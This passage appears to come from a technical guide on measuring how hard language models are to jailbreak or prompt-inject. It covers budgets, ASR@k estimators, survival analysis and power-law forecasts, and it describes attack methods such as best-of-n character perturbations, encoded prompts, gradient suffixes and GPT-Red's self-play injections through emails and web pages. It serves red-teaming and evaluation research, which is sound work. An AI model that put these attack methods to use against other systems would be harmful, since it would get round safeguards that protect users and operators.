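The word "round" can also mean a turn in one continuing conversation, which is a different test. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. Single-message attacks succeeded about equally often against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.2%) and GPT-5.4 (2.7%), but attacks in conversations succeeded 11% and 25% of the time. Against three Amazon models, attacks succeeded less often in conversations than with single messages. Adding attempts to the original ones can't lower a success rate, so the conversation test was not just the single-message test with more attempts. The target's memory of earlier turns could partly explain the lower rates. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, giving the target a memory without changing the attacker's instructions cut ASR from 57% to 31%.

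### Attempts, tokens, dollars and hours

Suppose an attacker breaks model A on the 100th attempt and model B on the 30th. Each attempt costs $0.02 on A and $0.20 on B. Model B's provider also bans an account after ten refused requests, while A's provider doesn't ban accounts. A human attacker needs two minutes for each attempt and 15 minutes to set up a replacement account.

| Budget unit | Model A | Model B | Harder to break |
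|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 30 | A |
| Query charges | $2 | $6 | B |
| Accounts | 1 | 3 | B |
| Human time | 200 minutes | 90 minutes | A |

With a limit of 50 attempts, the tester would report that the attacks broke B but not A, while a limit of $3 would give the opposite result for the same attacks. The right unit is whichever resource would run out first for the attacker the tester has in mind. This may be patience for a person with a free account, or fresh accounts for a criminal group with good software.

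Attempts are the easiest unit to count, but testers differ widely in what they count as one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the gradient attack described earlier, normally makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce one short suffix. The tester may then submit that suffix and count it as a single attempt. Nasr and colleagues limited their automated search to 800 queries per scenario and counted every query.

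Attackers can also practise on a copy of the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that developed its attacks on a simulated vending-machine agent before using them on the real one in OpenAI's office. The attacker achieved all three of its aims, including cancelling another customer's order. Banning accounts does little to stop an attacker who has a good copy of the target and needs only a few live attempts.

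Tokens, the word fragments that models process, are a better measure of the work involved. Jain and colleagues estimate that their 945 runs used about 110 million tokens over 13,189 rounds. Much of this came from the attacker reprocessing its own history, so late rounds used more tokens than early ones. A token limit is therefore more restrictive for an attacker that learns from its history than for one that keeps guessing.

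Counting floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs, allows comparisons between models of different sizes. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a target with 70 billion parameters needs about ten times as much computation per token as one with 7 billion. If the target accounts for most of the computation, an equal limit on operations gives the attacker only about a tenth as many attempts against the larger model. Such a limit suits tests of open models that attackers run on their own hardware. It is rarely practical for commercial models, because most developers don't publish their models' sizes.

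The tester must also decide whether to count the computation used to train the attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computation as it used for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Counting all of this towards a single test would exceed the budget of almost any criminal, but dividing it among millions of attacks might add very little to each one.

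#### The price of a universal jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured robustness in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI. They combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and ran them on four leading models of July 2026. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks against xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that breaking those two would cost more than $14,000.

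Most of the fivefold price difference between Grok and Gemini arises because random attacks succeeded 3.5 times as often against Grok. When experts chose the combinations, the ratio fell to 1.7, with 385 of 500 attacks universal against Grok and 231 of 500 against Gemini. Grok looks weaker either way, but the price difference is better evidence of how the models compare under random search than against a knowledgeable attacker.

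The $14,000 figure is a lower bound for one particular way of searching. When a search finds no successful attack, the bound depends on how many attacks the tester tried and what each one cost, so a longer search can raise it even if the model stays the same. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. An adaptive attacker might break these models for less, or might fail at any affordable price.

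#### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological weapons in each of two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The earlier model took 10 minutes and the later one over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. In both cases the attack made the model answer almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

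Much of this fortyfold difference may reflect whether one known attack still worked, so it should not be read as a steady improvement in AI safety. The expert broke the earlier model with a weakness that was already public, but needed a new attack for the later one. The time needed also depends heavily on the type of request and on whether the model's weights are public. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and says that models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

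The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. This is slightly less than the 7 hours from 2025, but the newer test involved hacking and the older one biology, so the two figures do not show a decline. Better software also lets an expert do more in an hour, so the figures may fall over time even if models do not get any weaker. For example, the same article describes the team using its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to another system.

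### Should testers limit the attacker's budget?

Nasr and colleagues set no limit in principle on the attacker's computation, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They compare this with cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone could obtain. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours offers far less protection. In practice, they stopped their search at 800 queries. They expected that running several searches in parallel would also break GPT-5 Mini, the most resistant model, but they did not test this.

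Timm and colleagues treat the cost of breaking a model as the result. A safeguard that raises that cost from $58 to more than $14,000 does not stop a government, but it may stop a lone attacker or send them to a weaker model. The UK AI Security Institute adds that delay has some value, because it gives society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available.

The same data can make a defence look weak or strong, depending on whether we measure how often attacks succeed or how many queries they take. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and the median successful attack took 58 queries. With a defence called MELON, the success rate was 71% and the median was 110 queries. MELON mostly failed to prevent attacks but nearly doubled the median number of queries, though a few dozen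 extra queries is trivial for an automated attacker.

For comparing models, the effort needed to break each one is usually a more useful measure than whether it can be broken at all. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so testing with an unlimited attacker would put them all in the same category and wouldn't help a buyer choose between them. But Nasr and colleagues are right that a low success rate for attackers with limited resources doesn't justify calling a model secure. The effort required can also drop suddenly, because one person may spend weeks finding a jailbreak and then publish it, after which everybody else can use it with almost no effort, as in the 10-minute break by the institute's expert.

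### Targets that have trained against the attacker

A model trained against a particular attacker will usually look strong against it, even if a different attacker would succeed easily. Equal attack budgets do not correct for this. Nasr and colleagues note that training against adaptive attacks has produced real robustness in image-recognition models, but only to the kinds of attack used in training.

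GPT-Red is a good example because OpenAI uses it both to test its models and to train them. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and defenders learned at the same time by competing. In each exercise, GPT-Red controlled something a defender model would read, such as an email, a file or a banner on a web page. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. By the end, it could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5.

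OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and it had used earlier versions of the attacker in training each production model since GPT-5.3. It reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but not how well GPT-5.6 Sol would resist an equally strong attacker that wasn't used in its training. OpenAI did measure success in scenarios that it had kept out of training, which guards against a model memorising particular situations but not against its learning the patterns in one attacker's attacks.

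If somebody used GPT-Red to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol would have the advantage of being familiar with GPT-Red. Familiarity can also help the attacker. GPT-Red learned in training to break the defenders that OpenAI gave it, so it may be unusually good against models that resemble them.

The fairest remedy is to use an attacker that was not used to train any of the targets, and to keep it private so that developers cannot train against it later. If no such attacker exists, a tester can use one from each developer and report the results for every pairing of attacker and target, as Jain and colleagues did with their three models. These results would show whether a model withstands only its own developer's attacker.

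### Humans against automated attackers

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human attackers, using its own copy of an existing prompt-injection arena. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Nasr and colleagues had found that humans did better than automated search. Their human contestants succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both sides attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

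Some of the contradiction may come from how each comparison counted people. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any contestant succeeded, and up to about 500 people tried each one. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The 100% is therefore the combined result of many people's attempts, and the contest gives little reason to think that a typical person beats the search.

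Pooling attackers' results can turn a low individual success rate into a high group rate. If each person had a 13% chance of breaking any given scenario, and their results were independent, 20 people would break it with probability 1 − 0.87²⁰, or about 94%. Real attackers tend to fail on the same hard scenarios, so the true figure would be lower. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement whether 13% is the success rate for individuals or for a whole group. If it is for individuals, the two human results may not conflict. If it is for a large group, then GPT-5.1 was much harder for people to break than the systems in the earlier contest, or the people had much less time.

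The budgets also differed. Nasr and colleagues found that people needed fewer queries than the search, and the best participant needed as few as 50. But they seem to have counted queries per person. If 100 people make 50 queries each, the target faces 5,000 queries, while the search made at most 800. The search also ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think restarting it would have helped considerably. The $20,000 in prizes gave people a reason to persist, but the rules also rewarded shorter attacks, so some contestants kept submitting after they had succeeded. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts or how much time each side had.

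The automated attackers were not equivalent either. The search by Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, while GPT-Red was trained specifically to attack, in a very large run against OpenAI's own defender models. Its target was a single OpenAI model, whereas the earlier contest covered models from several developers with various added defences.

Specialised training probably explains part of GPT-Red's better result. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which had instructions but no specialised training, on ten scenarios in which a coding agent could leak private data. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens. Because both attackers faced the same agent on the same tasks, this is better evidence of progress in automated attacks than the difference between 69% and 84%. It is less certain whether such an attacker now beats skilled people. A fair test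 would have both attack the same targets with the same limits on attempts and cost, and would report results for each person as well as for the group.

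## Measuring success within a fixed number of attempts

Even when attackers are equally strong and have equal budgets, testers still need a way to calculate a success rate from the attempts. Many use ASR@k, the share of goals on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The calculation depends on whether the attempts are independent, such as random variants of one prompt, or each attempt builds on the last.

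### Why the average success rate is not enough

Let p be the per-goal success probability, meaning the chance that a single attempt works on one particular goal. If attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Some goals are harder than others, so each goal i has its own probability pᵢ. For a test with m goals, ASR@k is the average of the per-goal results:

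ASR@k = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

For more than one attempt, averaging the probabilities before applying the formula gives the right answer only if every goal is equally hard. Suppose attacks on model A succeed in 2% of attempts on every goal, while attacks on model B succeed in 20% of attempts on a tenth of the goals and never succeed on the rest. Both models have an average p of 2%.

| Attempts per goal | ASR@k, model A | ASR@k, model B |
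|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

Extra attempts keep breaking new goals against model A, but against model B they mostly succeed on goals that the attacker has already broken, and ASR@k can never exceed 10%. A tester who knew only the 2% average would predict 18% and 87% for both models. Such a prediction can be too high but never too low, because for any given average, ASR@k is highest when all goals are equally hard.

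The ranking can also reverse as k grows. If 30% of attempts on model B's weak goals succeeded, model B would look less robust than model A with up to three attempts per goal, but more robust with four or more. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the ranking of two real attacks similarly reversed by 15 attempts.

Researchers who test code-writing models call the same quantity pass@k, and their results show how large the error from averaging can be. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's Codex model 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. If each sample had a 28.8% probability of success on every problem, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. But the probability varied widely between problems, and was 90%, 17% and 0.5% for three examples in the paper.

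### Estimating ASR@k from recorded attempts

Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester makes n attempts on each goal and counts the successes, c. The obvious estimate is the plug-in formula, which uses c/n in place of p:

1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ.

This tends to be too low. Chen and colleagues use an exact estimator instead:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k recorded attempts that contain no success. Each selection is a fair sample of what k attempts might produce, so the average over all selections is correct on average, or unbiased.

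Suppose one of 20 recorded attempts succeeds and the tester wants ASR@10. The exact estimator gives 50%, the chance that ten of those attempts selected at random include the successful one. The plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains the difference for a related measure, success on all k attempts. The plug-in formula is equivalent to drawing from the recorded attempts with replacement, so the draws can repeat the same failure and leave out the success.

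The plug-in formula gives 40% because one success in 20 suggests that p is 5%, but its estimates are too low on average. If p really is 5%, the true value is 40%, and some tests of 20 attempts will record no successes while others record two or three. Over many such tests, the exact estimator averages 40% and the plug-in formula about 34%. With 200 attempts per goal, the plug-in formula falls short by less than one percentage point. A tester who used it with 20 attempts per goal on one model and 200 on another could therefore make the first model look about six points safer even if the two were identical.

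The exact estimator needs n to be at least as large as k, because one cannot select 30 attempts from a record of 20. Estimating success for k larger than n means predicting beyond the recorded attempts, which requires further assumptions. If n equals k, each goal scores 0 or 1, an unbiased but noisy estimate. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) advises making n reasonably large relative to k, and Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for k up to 100.

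Testers should apply the estimator to each goal separately and then average the results. Pooling all of model B's attempts would hide that its successes come from a tenth of the goals and give an ASR@10 of about 18% instead of 9%.

Testers should also fix n in advance. Many attack programs stop at the first success, which makes c/n too high. If p is 2% and the program always stops at its first success, c/n averages about 8%, because a lucky success on the first attempt counts as 100%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, report this problem in jailbreak data they reanalysed, though they consider it a minor correction to their main results. Attempts on each request in that data ended at the first success or after 10,000 tries. A tester whose program stops early can avoid the problem by reporting the share of goals broken by attempt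 k, for any k up to the limit.

### Checking that the attempts are different

These formulas assume that every attempt is a new chance to succeed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that some of their own tests did not meet this condition. They studied best-of-n attacks, which draw many variants of a prompt and keep the first that works, and made 100 draws for each of 100 harmful requests. One attack altered characters at random, so every prompt was different. The other used a fixed template to encode the request as a programming task, so all 100 prompts for a request were identical. The target model's temperature was zero and its random seed was fixed, so its responses had no intended source of variation either. The 100 draws of the encoded prompt were therefore one attempt repeated 100 times, apart from small numerical differences in how the server processed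 them.

Reading the replies would not have revealed this, because each was a genuine reply from the model. The success rate per attempt was still valid, but ASR@100 didn't describe an attacker making 100 different attempts. If the prompt and the target are both deterministic, the attack succeeds either every time or never. ASR@100 then equals ASR@1, and repeated attempts appear to give the attacker no advantage. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 for both attacks and reran all the tests. Raising it only for the encoded prompts would have made the comparison unfair.

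In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B at different temperatures, with and without SAGE, a defence that tells the target to assess each request before answering it. With SAGE, the encoded prompts succeeded within 100 draws on 59 of the 100 requests at temperature 1, but on only 16 at temperature zero. Without SAGE, they succeeded on 96 at temperature 1 and 83 at temperature zero. Temperature also affects how willing a model is to comply, so lost variation may not explain the whole drop. But with SAGE in place, a tester who used temperature zero would have missed most of the successes available to an attacker at temperature 1.

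As a check, Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the number of distinct replies for each goal by the number of draws, then taking the median over goals. Their main tests scored between 0.97 and 1.00 after the repair. They treat a low score as a warning rather than an error, because a filter that blocks requests usually returns the same refusal each time. A strong defence can therefore produce a low score even when every prompt is different. Counting distinct prompts as well helps to distinguish this case from one in which the prompts repeat.

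A high score doesn't prove that the attempts are independent, since two replies can differ by a single word. Different prompts may also test the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues compared random character changes with paraphrases, using a median of 100 distinct prompts per request for each method. One filter let through at least one character variant for 93 requests and at least one paraphrase for 67. With another filter, the numbers were 53 and 86. The same number of distinct prompts can give an attacker very different chances of success, depending on what the filter is sensitive to.

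Repeating one prompt helps an attacker even less against a filter that checks only the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues sent the second filter 100 copies of each encoded prompt, it let through every copy for 10 requests and no copies for 86. For those requests, sending 100 copies was no better than sending one at getting past the filter, though copies that got through could still draw different replies from the target.

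### Queries to first success

ASR@k can hide differences in effort when two attacks eventually break most goals. With no defence in place, the encoded prompts broke 95 requests on Llama-3.1-8B within 100 draws and the character changes broke 89. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report queries to first success, the average position of the first success if the recorded draws came in random order. For a goal with c successes in M draws, this is

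(M + 1) / (c + 1).

A goal with 50 successes in 100 draws scores about 2, and a goal with one success scores 50.5. Zhang and colleagues report the median score over the goals on which the attack succeeded. Across three undefended models, the median was between 1.5 and 1.8 queries for the encoded prompts and between 11.2 and 25.2 for the character changes.

This median, like the average number of attempts discussed earlier, leaves out every goal the attack never broke, so readers also need to know the share of goals broken.

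The result also depends on M, the number of draws. With 100 draws, it can't exceed 50.5, even though a goal with a 1% success probability takes 100 attempts on average. Two models can be compared on this measure only if the tester made the same number of draws on each.

### Success curves for adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker's attempts within a run are not independent, so the formula for independent attempts can be badly wrong. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, the formula would have predicted no successes against GPT-5.4 based on the first-round results, but nearly a tenth of the runs later succeeded.

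The exact estimator can't fix this by selecting attempts from within a run. Attempts 3, 8 and 15, for example, would count as three attempts, but the attacker needed the replies to all fourteen earlier attempts to write the fifteenth.

The tester should instead treat each whole run as one observation, restarting the attacker several times on each goal with a new random seed and no memory of earlier runs, and recording the attempt on which each run first succeeds. For any budget, the success rate on a goal is the share of its runs that succeeded within that budget. Averaging these rates over goals at each budget gives a curve of success against budget. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such curves because results at a single budget can hide how much extra attempts contribute.

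The exact estimator becomes useful again for estimating what an attacker could achieve by restarting. In this case, n is the number of runs, c is the number of successful runs and k is the number of runs the attacker can afford. If 3 of 10 runs succeed on a goal, each with a limit of 15 attempts, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is

1 − C(7, 3) / C(10, 3) = 1 − 35/120, or about 71%.

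This describes three separate searches of up to 15 attempts each. One continuous search of 45 attempts might do better, because it can learn for longer, or worse, because it can't escape a bad start.

#### Runs that end without success

If a run reaches its attempt limit without success, the tester knows only that the first success would have come later, if at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If every unsuccessful run reaches the same limit, censoring does not affect the results up to that limit, so the tester can calculate the share of runs that have succeeded by each attempt. A curve of these shares should stop at the limit.

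Interrupted runs make the success rate harder to measure. Suppose a tester starts ten runs on one goal with a limit of 20 attempts. Two runs succeed on attempt 4, a service outage ends three others after attempt 8, one succeeds on attempt 12, and four reach the limit without success. Counting the interrupted runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%, which is probably too low because some of them might have succeeded later. Leaving them out gives 3 of 7, or 43%, which is probably too high because it ignores the eight failed attempts in each interrupted run.

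The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) applies it to programs that watch a stream of data and raise an alarm when something changes. At each success, the estimator multiplies the share of runs not yet successful by the fraction of continuing runs that fail at that point:

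| Attempt | Runs still going | What happens | Share not yet successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2 succeed | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 8 | 8 | an outage ends 3 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 succeeds | 0.80 × 4/5 = 0.64 |
| 20 | 4 | all 4 reach the limit | 0.64 |

The success curve is 1 minus the last column. It rises to 20% at attempt 4 and 36% at attempt 12, then stays flat until it ends at attempt 20. The calculation includes each interrupted run only up to the attempt where it stopped.

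This works only if the runs that ended early were about as likely to succeed later as those that continued. A random outage usually meets this condition. The condition fails if the provider bans the attacker's account, because the ban is part of the defence being tested. If the attacker could not open another account, the tester should count a banned run as a failure at all larger budgets. The same applies if the attacker program stops because it rates the goal as unachievable. When only a few runs fail for technical reasons, rerunning them is simpler.

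Runs can also end early when the tester sets the budget in one unit and plots success against another. If every run has a limit of 20 attempts but some runs cost $1 and others $3, the unsuccessful runs end at different points on a curve of success against dollars. The cheap runs may have a different chance of later success than the expensive ones, so it is safer to set the limit in the same unit as the curve.

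## Predicting success at budgets too large to test

A tester who makes 100 attempts per goal can estimate ASR@k for any k up to 100, but an attacker with an automated program might make 10,000. That many attempts on a few hundred goals takes millions of queries per model, so researchers try to predict success at large budgets from tests at small ones. These predictions can be quite accurate if the attempts are independent and the attacker's budget is about ten times the tester's. They depend mostly on the goals that no attempt has achieved yet, which are the ones the tester knows least about.

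### The power law in Best-of-N Jailbreaking

Much of this work builds on a best-of-n attack that makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as shuffling letters or switching capitals. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested it on 159 requests from the standard HarmBench set, with up to 10,000 versions of each. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

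They found that the results for most models roughly followed the formula

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts per request, and a and b are constants that they estimated separately for each model. This is a power law, meaning that one quantity is proportional to a power of another. The left-hand side is zero when the attack breaks every request and grows as ASR falls, so it measures how far the attacker is from complete success. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies that distance by the same factor, 10^(−b). The two figures for Claude imply that b is about 0.28 and the factor about 0.53. The law would then predict an ASR of 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

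To test whether the law could forecast, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to results from 1,000 attempts per request and predicted the attack success rate at the full budget, which was 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for image and speech versions of the attack. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

The results departed from the power law in several ways. Forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR, and success against GPT-4o seemed to rise slightly faster than a power law predicts. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large N because of judging errors. The program stopped working on a request once the automated judge reported a success, and people later rejected some of those successes, so the flattening doesn't show that any requests were unbreakable.

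### Why the hardest goals set the pace

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the power law is puzzling, because success on a single goal doesn't follow one. The probability that N independent attempts all fail, (1 − p)ᴺ, shrinks exponentially, which is far faster than a power law. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the probability that all fail is 37% after 100 attempts and only 0.004% after 1,000.

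The explanation is that goals differ in difficulty. The attacker breaks the easy ones early, so the remaining goals are harder on average and further progress slows down. Feng and colleagues derive the exact rate by assuming that p varies across goals according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to

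p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1).

A small α places many goals very close to zero. The expected share of goals still unbroken after N attempts, U(N), is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over this distribution:

U(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ × p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two powers of (1 − p) combine into (1 − p)^(β+N−1), so the integral has the same form as before with β + N in place of β. This gives

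U(N) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When N is large, adding α to the argument of the gamma function multiplies its value by about N^α. The second bracket is therefore close to N^(−α), and

U(N) ≈ C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

The simplest case is α = β = 1, where every value of p is equally likely. The formula then gives exactly 1/(N + 1), so about 1% of goals remain unbroken after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000.

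The result can also be seen without the integral. After N attempts, the attacker has broken almost all goals with p well above 1/N and few of those with p well below it. In a Beta distribution, the share of goals with p below 1/N is roughly proportional to N^(−α). How fast the unbroken share shrinks at large budgets therefore depends on how many goals have p close to zero, while β affects only the constant C. When ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the unbroken share, so the b that Hughes and colleagues fitted corresponds to α.

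Schaeffer and colleagues prove a more general version. At large N, success follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The rest of the distribution does not affect the exponent. This also explains why Llama 3 8B departed from the power law in the data from Hughes and colleagues. The attack could break every request within the budget, so there was no build-up of requests with p near zero to slow it down.

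The attacker breaks the remaining goals faster when α is larger. A tenfold increase in attempts leaves 63% of the remaining goals unbroken if α is 0.2, but only 16% if α is 0.8. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.

Differences in α can explain why attacks change rank as the budget grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes, succeeded more often than random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes, so each tenfold increase in attempts reduced the number of goals not yet achieved by about 31% for ADV-LLM and 57% for the random changes. Target models can change rank in the same way, so a tester who expects attackers to persist should estimate α for each model as well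 as the attack's success rate at a small budget.

### Forecasting from 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues turned this derivation into a forecasting method called SABER. They tested it on the three attacks and two targets described earlier, with two judges, for a total of twelve combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request, drew 100 of them at random and used those to predict ASR@1,000. SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive plug-in formula.

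The table shows the results against GPT-4.1-mini, scored with HarmBench's own judge. Jailbreak-R1 is a model trained to rewrite requests using various strategies.

| Attack | Actual ASR@1,000 | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random text changes | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

The naive method does badly because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER instead chooses the α and β that make the whole set of success counts most probable. A count of zero then suggests that p is small rather than zero.

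SABER's forecasts were still too low in nine of the twelve combinations, so it tends to understate the risk. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine combinations. In the others, either it failed narrowly or more requests than expected had success rates near 0% or 100%.

#### A worked forecast

The version of SABER that usually worked best starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and uses the fitted distribution only for α:

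ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack breaks 60% of goals within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.40 × (100/1,000)^0.4 = 1 − 0.40 × 0.398, or about 84%.

If α has a standard error of 0.05, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.50. Putting those two values into the formula gives a forecast between 80% and 87%.

Feng and colleagues calculate their interval this way, which treats the 60% as exact. If the tester measured it on 160 goals drawn from a larger population, it has a standard error of about four percentage points. Including that error, and assuming it is independent of the error in α, widens the interval to about 79% to 88%. The true interval is probably wider still, because both estimates come from the same goals and an unusually resistant selection would tend to lower both. It is safer to resample the goals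 many times, repeat the whole forecast each time and see how much the result varies.

#### Fitting the distribution or the curve

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, an earlier study by Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), supports fitting the distribution of p instead of drawing a line through the success rates. The study used recorded results from jailbreaks, mathematics problems and coding problems, with 10,000 attempts on each item. It fitted each method to a small part of the data and compared the forecasts with the full record. Straight-line fits on logarithmic axes often predicted success rates above 100%, while a Beta distribution fitted to the success counts gave the most accurate forecasts.

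They trace part of the problem to the points used to fit the line. The estimates for 10, 20 and 50 attempts all come from the same data, so they share errors, and some are more precise than others, whereas ordinary regression assumes independent, equally precise points. The curve's slope can also change as the budget grows, in which case a line that fits the small budgets very well will still miss the large ones.

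#### Where to spend the attempts

A tester with a limited number of attempts has to choose between more goals and more attempts on each. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about 1,000 goals and ten attempts on each. Most jailbreak sets have far fewer than 1,000 goals, so a tester who has used every valid goal can spend the rest of the budget on more attempts per goal.

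Kazdan and colleagues suggest giving each new attempt to the goal with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by choosing the goal with the fewest attempts. At large budgets, the attacker will break an easy goal whether its success probability per attempt is 25% or 75%, so measuring that probability precisely hardly matters. In simulations, this method did much better than spreading attempts evenly when most goals were easy and a few were very hard. On the real data, they had difficulty separating this benefit from that of the better fit. Because the method gives goals different numbers of attempts, the tester has no common starting point like the 60% above and must rely on the whole fitted distribution.

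### Does success really follow a power law?

All of these forecasts assume that the exponent settles at a fixed value as N grows. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that it does not. Biroli borrows a model from physics in which each goal has a barrier of height E and an attempt succeeds with probability p = e^(−E). If barrier heights follow a normal distribution across goals, p follows a log-normal distribution. Far fewer goals then have p extremely close to zero than under a Beta distribution, so the attacker's progress slows less and the exponent keeps rising.

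Biroli tested this with 400 harmful requests and 10,000 attempts on each. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. The exponent would rise at first even with a Beta distribution, because N^(−α) is accurate only at large N. It should then level off at α, but Biroli found no sign of this.

The log-normal model also forecast better than a Beta model like that of Feng and colleagues. Biroli fitted it to 100 variants of each request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 variants. On two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the predicted share was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. The log-normal model was still more accurate under a stricter judge and on requests left out of the fit.

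This matters more when more goals remain unbroken. An error by a factor of two in the unbroken share barely changes the ASR if the true share is 0.1%, but if it is 16%, the forecast could be 68% or 92% when the true ASR is 84%. Biroli's fit also used 300 replies to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 replies per request, which is more than most testers could collect. Most of the tests added random noise to the AI model's internal representation of the request, which an attacker cannot do through a commercial service, although the statistical model's structure also held for random changes to the text.

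#### A faster fall at large budgets

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a different departure from the power law. They added adversarial text to requests and sampled many replies. When the attack was weak relative to the target's safeguards, the unbroken share followed the usual power law, C × k^(−ν), where k is the number of samples. When the attack was strong, the share fell much faster:

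C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The extra exponential factor appears if even the most resistant goal has some minimum chance of breaking on each attempt. If that minimum is 0.5%, every goal has at least a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of breaking within 1,000 attempts. A power law fitted at 100 attempts could easily predict 84% instead. Halder and colleagues found that results for an attacked GPT model stayed close to the power law, while those for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B departed from it substantially.

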